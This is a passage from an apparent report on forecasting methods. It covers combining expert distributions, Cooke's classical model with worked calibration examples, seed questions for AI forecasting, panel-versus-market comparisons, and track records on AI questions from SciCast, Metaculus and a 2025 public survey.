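Unless the experts have agreed on one distribution, someone must combine several. The easiest way is to average the end points of their intervals, but this works poorly. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts with 90% intervals of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives 5 to 6, a range that neither expert believes and that looks as precise as the originals. The alternative is to average the probabilities that the experts assign to each value, which gives a distribution from about 0 to 11 that is wide because the experts disagree.

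The choice of averaging method also affects central estimates. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distribution was close to 200.

IDEA panels still often average quantiles because it is simple. Hemming and colleagues compared the two methods using answers from 58 volunteers. The organisers had randomly divided the volunteers into eight groups and asked them 13 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. The typical group's 90% intervals contained 77% of the true values with averaged quantiles and 85% with averaged distributions, a difference of one question.

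### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s the mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they measure their own uncertainty, so that overconfident experts count for less. Organisers have since used this "classical model" for nuclear safety, melting ice sheets and the long volcanic eruption on Montserrat. Experts usually answer alone, in an interview or after a group briefing, which limits the influence of loud colleagues.

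Besides the target questions, experts answer seed questions, whose answers they don't know but the organisers already know or will soon learn. According to Hanea and Nane, the best seed questions are forecasts in the same field that resolve shortly after the panel meets. For example, a panel that met in November 2019 to forecast vaccination rates for 2030 could have estimated figures due in an official report that December. Unpublished past data from the same field and forecasts in a neighbouring field are acceptable, but past data from a neighbouring field are a last resort. Seed questions should have the same format as the target questions and require judgment rather than memory. Panels usually use ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane would prefer at least 15 for a day-long workshop.

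In the calibration test, an expert's three quantiles divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values. Suppose two experts, Avery and Blake, answer ten seed questions.

| Where the true value fell | Expected in ten | Avery | Blake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Between the 5% quantile and the median | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
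| Between the median and the 95% quantile | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

The test measures the gap between the observed shares s and the expected shares p over M questions:

2M × Σ s ln(s/p).

For Avery this is 20 × (0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45)) = 0.89. For Blake it is 20 × (0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.45)) = 15.0.

If an expert's quantiles are right and the questions are independent, this number roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Avery scores 0.83 and Blake about 0.002. With ten questions, 0.83 is the highest possible score, because the expected counts include halves and the actual counts must be whole numbers.

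Small differences in the score mean little because the chi-square approximation is rough with only ten questions. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into a gap between 0.83 and 0.39. An accurate expert can also score low. Hemming and colleagues point out that a true value equal to the expert's median counts as falling in the interval below it. An expert whose median was exactly right on nine of ten questions, and whose 5% quantile was too high on the other, would have a pattern of 1, 9, 0, 0 and a score of about 0.003.

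**The information score.** An expert could pass the calibration test by giving enormous intervals most of the time, so the model also rewards concentrated answers. The analyst takes a range that covers all the experts' answers, plus a margin of usually 10% at each end, and compares each expert's distribution with a flat one over that range. The score for one question is

Σ f ln(f/r),

where f is the probability the expert puts in each of the four intervals (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05) and r is the share of the range that the interval covers. The analyst then averages over the questions.

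On a range of 0 to 100, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.1. Quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.1, despite their wider spread, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

An expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information. If Avery's information score is 0.55 and Blake's is 1.1, the products are about 0.46 and 0.002, so Blake gets about 0.4% of the total weight despite being twice as informative. If Blake's calibration had been 0.39, the product would have been 0.43, and the two experts would have had almost equal weight. Calibration therefore largely determines the weights, while information separates experts who are similarly calibrated. In a common variant, the analyst recalculates information for every question, so experts get less weight on questions where they give wide intervals.

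Experts whose calibration falls below a threshold get no weight. The theory behind the model requires some threshold, so that honest answers earn the best score in the long run, but doesn't determine its value. Analysts usually try each expert's calibration score as the threshold, grade the resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keep the threshold that scores best. One or two experts often end up with all the weight. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits this procedure to a colleague, Simon French, and notes that some practitioners set the threshold low enough to keep everyone in. Experts with no weight still help to determine the range.

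The Brier score would be a simpler basis for weights, but Nane and Cooke argue that it can reward the wrong person. They imagine two forecasters who each give the chance of rain on 1,000 days, using ten levels from 5% to 95% equally often. One is perfectly calibrated. For the other, it rains on 1% of the days with forecasts below 50% and on 99% of the rest. The calibrated forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.17, and the other gets a better score of 0.09 (lower is better). But the example also weakens their argument, because the badly calibrated forecaster can tell wet days from dry ones almost perfectly and so is more useful to someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

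Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights encourage experts to be honest on each question. With few seed questions, they may not. Suppose an expert's honest intervals for ten questions would contain every true value, with half the values below the expert's medians and half above. The pattern is then 0, 5, 5, 0, and the calibration score is 0.55. The expert could raise the score to 0.83 by deliberately setting one interval too high and another too low. This would require knowing two of the answers fairly well, so it is more a theoretical weakness than a likely form of cheating.

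### Do the weights beat a plain average?

The first reason to weight experts' answers is that experts differ so much. Cooke and colleagues assembled 49 classical-model studies carried out since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, so Blake is closer to the typical expert than Avery is.

Weights tend to look good on the questions used to set them, so they need to be tested on new ones. Because the target questions rarely resolve, researchers set the weights using only some of the seed questions and test the combined answers on the rest.

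Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied with 13 studies that each had at least 16 seed questions, using each half of the questions to predict the other half. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 20 of the 26 resulting comparisons.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain why hiding one question is unfair to performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. Weights based on how well each expert's forecast fits the tosses are equal, so the combined forecast is a sensible 50%. If one tail is hidden, the expert who expected heads fits the remaining tosses better and gets four times the other's weight.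 The combined forecast for heads then rises to 68%, leaving only 32% for the hidden tail. Hiding a head has the opposite effect, so the weights always favour the expert who thought the hidden result less likely.

The objection is sound, though it applies in a milder form to any test that hides part of a small set of questions. Colson and Cooke hid every possible combination of 20% of the questions, and performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to all 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42. Any remaining bias of this kind would have worked against performance weights.

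These wins are on a score that multiplies calibration by information. Performance weights were less well calibrated on hidden questions, with an average calibration score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights, but they won because their distributions were much more concentrated. In the 33-study test, they had about twice the information of equal weights, which corresponds roughly to intervals half as wide. A planner choosing between two budgets would welcome the narrower intervals, but somebody preparing for the worst case might prefer the wider, slightly better calibrated ones.

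The weights can depend heavily on which seed questions the analyst uses. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight under at least one of these choices, and seven of the eight received none under some choices and all of it under others. Cooke and colleagues accept that their test supports the weighting method but not any particular set of weights.

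They also tested whether the differences between experts were just luck by shuffling answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. Luck alone should have put the real panel's average calibration in the top 5% of the shuffled results in two or three of the 49 studies, but it landed there in 20. Some experts are therefore better than others at judging their own uncertainty, but ten questions may not be enough to identify them.

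Much of this evidence comes from Cooke and co-authors. The Great Barrier Reef exercise is a useful addition because its organisers designed it for IDEA. Hemming and colleagues found that the typical group's combined score rose from 0.41 with equal weights to 0.50 or 0.60 with the two optimised versions of performance weights. Calibration was unchanged, and the gain came from information. But they scored the weights on the same questions they had used to set them, and they stress that improvement is not guaranteed. In *Continuous Distributions and Measures of Statistical Accuracy for Structured Expert Judgment*, Rongen, Nane and colleagues (2025) address the concern that performance weights do better only on the model's own test. They applied five measures of calibration to the 49 studies, and performance weights did better on four.

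For single best guesses, an organiser can get most of the improvement without seed questions by asking experts for full ranges and averaging the resulting distributions with equal weights. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging only the experts' medians typically produced errors 1.46 times as large as this method did, and 1.65 times as large as the best performance weights did.

### Can anyone write good seed questions for AI?

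AI offers a steady supply of the best kind of seed question, which asks experts to forecast a number that will be known within a few months, such as a benchmark score, a price or the electricity use of data centres. A panel that meets every month could collect 15 of these questions within a season.

Questions about the past are harder to use because AI results become public quickly, and specialists remember them or can look them up in seconds. Hanea and Nane want a facilitator present when remote experts answer such questions. Questions about unpublished company results would avoid the problem, but panellists who work at those companies may know the answers.

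Seed questions with old answers can also favour the wrong experts when a field speeds up. Mathematicians had solved only one Millennium Prize Problem in 25 years when AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, followed that November. Seed questions from those 25 years would have favoured experts who expected slow progress to continue, and the cut-off could have given them all the weight. Even recent questions only test how well calibrated experts are about the next few months, and nobody can yet check whether those who do well on them are also well calibrated about 2040.

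The calibration test also assumes that the questions are independent, which is hard to arrange in AI. Suppose a new model is much better and cheaper than Blake expected. Three benchmark scores land above Blake's 95% quantiles and three prices land below the 5% quantiles. The pattern is 3, 2, 2, 3, and Blake loses nearly all weight for one mistake. An expert who guessed right about that one model would score very well on equally little evidence. Organisers can reduce the problem by spreading the questions over areas that aren't all affected by the same release, such as chip supply, hiring, regulation and use in hospitals. But these areas are further from the target question, and Hanea and Nane note that researchers don't yet know how well experts' skill carries over to neighbouring fields.

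Finally, many questions about AI concern events rather than quantities. Cooke proposed a version of the model for probabilities, but analysts have rarely used it, and it needs many more seed questions. An organiser can sometimes turn an event into a quantity by asking when it will happen instead of whether it will happen by 2030. This works poorly for an event that may never happen, because an expert who sees a 30% chance of that cannot give a date for the 95% quantile.

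Seed questions about AI are most useful when the panel is forecasting near-term quantities and each round uses a new set. For distant questions, they can still identify experts whose intervals are far too narrow, but a good score on them is a weak reason to give one expert all the weight. An organiser could publish the equally weighted answer next to the performance-weighted one to show readers how much the result depends on the seed questions.

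## Tests of both methods on the same questions

Researchers have to put the same questions to a panel and an open market to compare them, because a panel's score on its own seed questions doesn't show whether a market would have done better. They have rarely done this, and when they have, something besides the method usually differed too.

### Students guessing statistics

In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 small groups, 11 for each of four methods. Some groups met face to face and agreed on answers. In "nominal groups", students wrote down estimates, discussed them and then gave final estimates privately, much as IDEA panels do. The rest sat at separate computers and used either a two-round Delphi or a play-money market with an automated market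 maker. In a one-hour session, each group estimated ten percentages from an almanac, with an older figure as a starting point. One question gave the share of Americans aged 65 and over in 1900, 4.1%, and asked for the share in 2000, which was 12.4%.

The Delphi answers were off by an average of 5.6 percentage points, the nominal groups' by 5.9, the markets' by 7.1 and the meetings' by 7.2. These differences could easily be due to chance. Delphi beat the meetings on two questions and lost to them on none, while the markets lost to the meetings on three and beat them on none. Only Delphi did significantly better than a plain average of the estimates students wrote before any contact with their group.

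Graefe and Armstrong suspect that the markets performed worse because traders couldn't explain their trades. Students also found trading the hardest method to use. Graefe's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* (2009), draws on the same experiment. It adds that students overrode the market's answers more often than those of the other methods, and that this made them less accurate.

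This is only weak evidence against markets, which are supposed to combine facts that different people hold. Nobody had special knowledge to contribute on almanac questions, and a typical market had only five or six traders. The meetings also had no bosses present who might have discouraged people from speaking.

### Five predictions about digital media

Graefe's thesis also describes a field experiment on technology. In June 2007 a European Commission project ran an online Delphi about the future of films, games, books and other creative industries. Its invitations reached 1,111 experts, of whom 288 began the questionnaire. Graefe took five of its 36 statements and opened two play-money markets on them for two weeks. One was for experts, of whom 18 traded, and the other for first-year information science students, of whom 20 traded. The statements were:

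- More than 20% of all books are bought in electronic form.
- Most people actively take part in entertainment such as interactive TV.
- More than 20% of citizens are present in a virtual world such as Second Life.
- 3D displays are the most common kind for playing online games.
- Media shared over peer-to-peer networks normally carry digital rights management, a form of copy protection.

Traders priced four possible outcomes for each statement (up to 2010, 2011 to 2020, after 2020, and never), making 20 contracts in all. In both markets, the rank correlation between the prices and the Delphi percentages was 0.6, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Graefe concluded that markets had performed as well as Delphi on long-term problems.

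The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because Graefe didn't compare either method's forecasts with what happened. Payment couldn't wait until 2020, so Graefe based each contract's payout on the Delphi result. If the Delphi panel gave a date 25%, the contract for that date was worth 25. Traders who wanted the €200 first prize therefore had to guess what the panel would say, whatever they believed.

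The traders' guesses were also rough. The average gap between a price and the Delphi percentage was 109% of that percentage in the expert market and 124% in the student market, partly because traders overpriced dates that the Delphi panel thought unlikely. The experiment shows that a few dozen people, including first-year students, could roughly anticipate a panel's opinion. Both sets of forecasts could now be scored for the 2010 and 2020 deadlines, but someone would first have to define taking an active part in interactive TV.

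### Forecasting whether a study will replicate

Replication projects repeat published experiments with new participants to see whether the results hold, which gives forecasters dozens of similar questions with clear answers. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts for 103 findings from four such projects in psychology, economics and other social sciences. Researchers recruited through blogs, mailing lists and Twitter first stated probabilities in a survey, then traded on the same findings in real-money prediction markets for up to two weeks. The analysis includes only people who did both, so any difference between the methods can't be due to one having more skilled forecasters.

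If a forecast of at least 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right on 73% of the findings and the survey averages on 66%, a gap that could be due to chance. The average distance between the forecast and the outcome, a finer measure, was significantly lower for the markets (0.384) than for the survey (0.423).

But average distance rewards exaggeration, so it is not a proper score. Someone who believes 70% should expect an error of 0.42 after saying 70% and only 0.30 after saying 100%. The market prices were further from 50% than the survey averages, so they had this advantage whether or not the traders knew more. When Gordon and colleagues treated each survey answer as a yes or no vote and used the share of yes votes as the forecast, the same answers gave an error of 0.39, almost as low as the market's. The traders also had a second chance to think about every finding.

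The p-values reported in many of the original papers predicted replication as well as either method did. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. About 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of the others. These rates imply that predicting that only the first group would replicate would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the markets. The forecasters had links to the papers, and many probably used the p-values in their forecasts.

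Both methods in that study relied on volunteers from an open call. The closest thing to a direct comparison of a structured expert procedure and a market is SCORE, a programme that DARPA, the US defence research agency, began in 2019 to assess how far published social science can be trusted. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, two independent teams collected human forecasts. One team, the repliCATS project, had groups assess claims using the IDEA protocol, according to its dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*. The other team ran markets.

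*Replication Markets* (2020) explains that DARPA wanted scores for 3,000 publications but expected only about 100 replications with new data and 150 with existing data. Most of the market team's contracts would never pay out, a problem familiar from long-range technology forecasting. The team therefore added surveys with "peer prediction", which rewards people according to how their answers relate to other participants' answers, so payment doesn't depend on an outcome.

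When the results came out, the Population Association of America's summary, *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026), described human experts as reasonably accurate at forecasting replication. That description covers both teams together, so an organiser can't use it to choose between the two procedures. A ranking would also need careful interpretation, because separate teams ran the two systems and a difference in accuracy could come from the participants.

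### Choosing the people or choosing the system

*Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared four crowds on the same 136 questions in the last season of the IARPA tournament. Two were made up of superforecasters and two of ordinary volunteers, and the volunteer crowds were more than three times as large. One crowd of each kind traded in a market with Hanson's automated market maker, and the other made forecasts in a prediction poll, in teams whose members could share information.

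| System | Superforecasters | Ordinary volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |
| Team poll | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |

These are Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, twice the scale used earlier, so answering 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The superforecasters' scores were 20% better in the market and 23% better in the poll, far more than chance would produce. The polls' small lead over the markets was not statistically significant.

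Weighting and adjusting the ordinary volunteers' forecasts did not make up for their lower accuracy. The full poll formula gave the best ordinary volunteer about 16 times the weight of a typical one, favoured recent forecasts and extremized the result. A plain average of the superforecasters' latest probabilities still beat it by 15%.

The superforecasters were better than the larger crowds at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. They were no better calibrated, and in the market their calibration was slightly worse. An organiser who selected people on calibration alone could have overlooked them.

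Atanasov and colleagues assigned most of the ordinary volunteers at random, but not the superforecasters. Of the 107 who were already superforecasters the season before, 85 chose the poll, and most newly qualified ones stayed with the kind of system they had qualified in. The comparison between the two elite crowds is therefore not a true experiment. Superforecasters had also forecast in at least one earlier season, whereas 62% of the ordinary volunteers had just joined. The gain of about 20% reflects practice and commitment as well as talent.

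### Where the 30% claim comes from

People often say that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts could read secret material. The figure first appeared in a *Washington Post* column by David Ignatius on 1 November 2013. Ignatius relied on an unnamed participant in the IARPA project and cited no study.

People later cited an unpublished 2015 paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and colleagues in support of the figure. That paper is unlikely to be the column's source. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for Good Judgment Inc., point out that fewer than 20% of the paper's questions had closed when the column appeared.

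Goldstein's team compared the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal play-money market for US analysts, with the Good Judgment Project, the research team that won the IARPA tournament. They used 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014. The project's most accurate method took recent forecasts from its polls, gave more weight to people with good records, and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%. This method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' market.

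Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin reviewed this evidence for the consultancy Arb in *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022). They argue that much of the gap may come from how the forecasts were combined. The Good Judgment Project also ran an ordinary prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. A plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than the analysts. Goldstein's team had also picked the winning formula after seeing the results, although several other formulas came within 2% of it.

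The review at first called the winners superforecasters. A commenter, Tim Oliver, objected that the polls included thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment then confirmed that the study had no separate superforecaster group, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their text. Even after the correction, Atanasov and colleagues cited Goldstein's work in 2024 as showing that elite forecasters were more accurate than analysts with classified information.

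The polls may also have beaten both markets partly because they had better forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues say that all active superforecasters worked in the project's polls that season, so its ordinary market had none. The winning formula drew on the superforecasters' answers and favoured people with strong records. The study can't separate the effect of better forecasters from the effect of the formula.

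Another commenter questioned whether the analysts were forecasting in their areas of expertise. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have bet on the price of the rouble as a break from work. The analysts played for points, while volunteers who made at least 25 forecasts received a gift certificate, worth $250 that season.

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler offer an indirect defence. In the following season, superforecasters in their own market did about as well as the poll formula that had beaten the analysts the year before. But the two comparisons used different questions in different years, and finding no significant difference doesn't prove that two methods are equal. The evidence supports only the claim that one carefully tuned poll of volunteers beat one internal market of analysts by about a third.

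### Expert reports against a market of analysts

Another test of the analysts' market comes closer to comparing open with closed forecasting, with intelligence professionals on both sides. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) took 99 forecasts from 41 reports that gave the agreed view of leading specialists from several agencies. They posted the same questions on the market, which thousands of analysts had joined and several hundred used regularly.

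The reports expressed likelihood in words, so Stastny and Lehner asked five experienced analysts to read them and judge what probability each implied. The average distance from the outcome was 0.416 for the reports and 0.302 for the market. The market also did better on the Brier score.

Some of the reports' error may come from translating them into probabilities. At least two readers judged each of 83 questions, and on 22 of these their figures differed by 50 percentage points or more. In a published reply, Mandel's *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) adds that the traders were volunteers, who may have been unusually interested in forecasting and unusually good at it, and that they learned from seeing their results in the market.

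Neither the reports nor the market did well compared with a simple guess. About 18 of the 99 events happened, so answering 0% every time would have given an average distance of 0.18. Their poor results partly reflect the same flaw in the measure, but both also expected far too many events to happen. Of the 24 events to which the reports gave about a 70% chance, a third happened.

The reports' explanations were more useful than their forecasts. In 37 cases, a reader moved their probability away from a report's forecast after reading the report, and in 32 of those cases the new probability was more accurate. The readers had apparently learned from the analysis and drawn a better conclusion than the report's.

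### Five effects that the comparisons mix together

Accuracy may depend on who takes part, how many people there are, what they earn, how their answers are combined and how freely they can update them. The table shows how these factors differed in the comparisons that had a real outcome.

| Comparison | People | Incentive | Number | Combination | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi and market, almanac facts | Random students | Group prize; individual prize | About 5 each | Median; price | Once; continuous |
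| Survey and market, replication | The same researchers | Trading profits in the market only | The same | Mean; price | None; continuous |
| Superforecasters and volunteers | Chosen by record; anyone qualified | Similar, plus paid trips to workshops for superforecasters | 122–139; 404–430 | Same system, poll formula tuned separately | Continuous for both |
| Good Judgment poll and analysts' market | Public volunteers; analysts | Gift certificates; points | Thousands in each | Weighted formula; price | Continuous for both |
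| Expert reports and analysts' market | Specialists; self-selected analysts | Normal work; points | A few; hundreds | Agreed text; price | None; daily |

Selection has the strongest support, because Atanasov and colleagues found a similar gain from it in both the market and the poll. The selected crowds were more accurate even though they were smaller.

The number of participants matters more when traders must find each other to make a trade. In an earlier season, the Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either an order-book market or one with an automated market maker. The market with the automated market maker was more accurate on 147 questions, especially those that attracted few traders.

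Combining the same answers in a different way can change the result, as the survey votes on replication showed. But in the elite poll, the full formula added little to a plain average, probably because the organisers had already removed most of the people whose answers it would have given less weight.

To estimate the effect of updating, Stastny and Lehner asked their readers to adjust each report's implied probability for events since its publication. The error fell from 0.416 to 0.394, which closed about a fifth of the gap with the market. The market's lead was also smaller on questions posted long after the report, though it should have been larger if fresh news explained it. These adjustments are a poor substitute for revisions by the reports' own authors, because the readers had to guess what each report would now imply.

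None of these studies changed only the incentive. Graefe and Armstrong cite two earlier comparisons of real and play money. One found no difference in accuracy for sports, while the other found that forecasts made with real money were more accurate for other events. Real money may therefore affect accuracy, but there is too little evidence to say how much.

### What carries over to technology

Only Graefe's field experiment used questions about technology, and it measured agreement. The other tests used questions on other subjects, so their results apply to technology to varying degrees.

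The case for an automated market maker transfers most easily to technical questions, because it depends on having few traders, which is normal for such questions, and not on the subject. The near tie between polls and markets probably transfers too, at least for questions with clear answers, so an organiser who can't run a market loses little by running a good poll.

Selecting forecasters by their track record should help with near-term technology questions. The IARPA tournament suited this method because it had 346 resolved questions over three seasons from which to identify the best forecasters, and a typical question lasted 82 days. Few areas of technology offer that many resolved questions, and, as with seed questions, skill at forecasting a few months ahead may not carry over to forecasting ten years ahead. Leech and Yagudin also had 40% confidence that expert knowledge matters more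 in machine learning than in geopolitics.

The replication results apply least to fast-moving technology, because those forecasters could look up how often earlier studies had replicated and read a p-value that was informative by itself. Someone estimating when AI will run a company has no equivalent figure. A better test of the two methods on technology would repeat Graefe's experiment with questions that resolve within a year or two, random assignment to the panel or the market, and the same prizes for accuracy in both.

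## Track records on technology and AI

Nobody has yet scored a panel and an open market on the same technology questions, so the next best evidence is their separate track records. On the open side, IARPA funded a large science prediction market, Metaculus has scored forecasts on its AI questions, and 421 volunteers forecast a single year of AI progress. On the closed side, the Forecasting Research Institute has collected forecasts from experts and superforecasters since 2022. Both kinds of forecaster have often underestimated AI progress. But their questions, dates and participants differ too much to show which method works better.

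### SciCast's unexplained 40%

SciCast, the market that let traders bet on linked questions, was the largest open attempt to forecast science and technology. The programme behind it ran from June 2013 to June 2015 and drew more than 10,000 participants and 700 questions, according to IARPA's *Forecasting Science & Technology (ForeST)*. The questions included when somebody would demonstrate a working graphene nano-antenna and what the consumer version of Google Glass would cost.

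IARPA says that independent testers found SciCast more accurate than current benchmarks "by up to 40%", but it doesn't name the benchmarks. The agency had planned to score the market against methods used in universities, industry and the intelligence agencies, so 40% may be the best result against any of several benchmarks. A magazine article about the project, Industry Tap's *Creating a “Social Process” to Answer Technology and Futurism Questions*, mentions a simple average of the crowd as a baseline but doesn't connect it with the 40%.

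The 40% figure means little without the benchmark. If the benchmark was a forecaster who always answers 50%, its Brier score would be 0.25, and a score 40% better would be 0.15. But if only one in five of the events happened, answering 20% to every question would score 0.16, so the market would have added almost nothing to a sensible guess. If the benchmark was instead an average of many people's forecasts that already scored 0.15, a 40% improvement would bring the score to 0.09, which would be an excellent result.

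The market was also less active than its membership suggests. Laskey and colleagues counted about 200 forecasts a day on some 800 questions, or one forecast per question every four days. Small payments for activity produced large spikes in trading, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. The organisers then tried paying for accuracy between November 2014 and March 2015, offering $2,250 in gift cards to each of the 15 best participants and $225 to each of the next 135.

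Overcoming Bias' *SciCast Pays Huge* explains that the ranking for the accuracy prizes counted expected points as well as points already won. The software calculated expected points from current market prices, so on questions that were still open, traders could win by guessing the price in March, regardless of the final outcome they expected.

Few technology questions resolve within four months. When SciCast launched, its market put the chance that Amazon would use drones for commercial deliveries by the end of 2017 at slightly better than even, according to George Mason University's *SciCast crowdsources forecasts on science and technology events and innovations* (2014). SciCast lost its main funding and closed in June 2015, before the question resolved.

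Sylak-Glassman, Williams and Gupta (2016) concluded in *Current and Potential Use of Technology Forecasting Tools in the Federal Government* that prediction markets work best for forecasts of up to five years, because people lose interest when the payoff is too far away. Within that limit, they thought markets suited fast-moving technologies well, because such fields offer few indicators to track and a market can attract experts with inside knowledge. But in their interviews for IARPA with potential customers at 11 US agencies and offices, only two people expressed interest in tools of this kind. More wanted help keeping up with technologies that already existed.

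### Metaculus on AI

In an analysis published in about 2023, Metaculus scored its group forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI, on which 2,052 people had made 10,497 forecasts. The questions covered funding, laws and company strategy as well as the abilities of AI systems. The community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207, averaged over the whole time each question was open. The Metaculus Prediction, a more elaborate aggregate that the site later dropped, scored 0.182.

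Critics had called Metaculus's performance on AI "near chance", citing a score of 0.237 on a smaller set of questions. Metaculus answered that forecasting 50% on every question scores 0.25 and that random probabilities score about 0.33. Its analysts also simulated a perfectly calibrated community forecast, which scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations. The record is therefore consistent with well-calibrated forecasts on hard questions.

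The community's score on AI may not reflect much skill, because 50% is an easy benchmark to beat. If 30% of the questions had resolved as yes, answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21 (lower is better), almost the same as the community. Metaculus didn't compare its forecasts with this kind of guess. The community's 2021 score across all subjects was about half its score on AI, but the scores don't show whether the AI questions were harder or the forecasters knew less about them.

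Metaculus did better on quantities, such as dates and benchmark scores, than on yes-or-no questions. People forecast a quantity with a full distribution, which implies a probability that the true value will fall at or below any given number. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the average of the Brier scores for these probabilities across the question's range. On 88 AI questions, the community forecast scored 0.096, a 44% improvement over the 0.172 scored by a flat distribution, which treats every value in the range as equally likely. On the yes-or-no questions, the improvement over answering 50% was 17%.

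The flat distribution scored 0.172, which suggests that the ranges revealed little about the answers and that forecasters had to work out for themselves where the answers lay. It might have been another easy benchmark if question writers had put the likeliest values in the middle of the range. The flat distribution would have scored about 0.083 if all the true values had fallen in the middle, and would have averaged 0.167 if they had been spread evenly.

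The Metaculus Prediction did slightly worse than the community on quantities, at 0.103. Extremizing had improved forecasts of events on the same subject, but one of the analysts told a reader that the community was already overconfident on the worst of the quantity questions, and extremizing made the problem worse.

### A public survey about 2025

The website AI Digest ran a simpler open exercise. Around the end of 2024, it invited its newsletter readers and X followers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people replied. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

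AI Digest let anyone take part, but its outreach mainly brought in people who already expected rapid progress. About 73% of the volunteers reported professional or academic experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

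| Question | When the survey ran | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems, human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
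| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or new technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks remarkably accurate, but it was easier than the 2% starting point suggests. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey, and the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks after the survey opened. A forecaster who knew about o3 had to predict a rise of 17 points rather than 39.

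The median also hid some poor forecasts. On RE-Bench, several people predicted scores above 1.82, roughly the highest average the problems allow. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 gave higher forecasts on FrontierMath than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate over the whole survey.

Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off for Cybench, where respondents underestimated scores. Some respondents pointed to the difficulty of the tasks but didn't extrapolate from the existing trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, since these would suggest that their models could help hackers. Respondents overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because they knew that companies trained their models to do well on it.

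The volunteers did much worse on revenue. Part of the error came from the organisers, whose starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true figure for the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The outdated figure therefore explains less than half of the gap. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, which even these AI optimists hadn't expected.

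They also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time, although three related questions are weak evidence of anyone's skill. A fourth forecast, on persuasion, has no score because OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025.

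Benchmark results may have been easier to forecast because forecasters could extrapolate from published scores. Epoch AI suggests that better data on AI's effects in the world would help forecasters predict those effects too.

### The 2022 tournament

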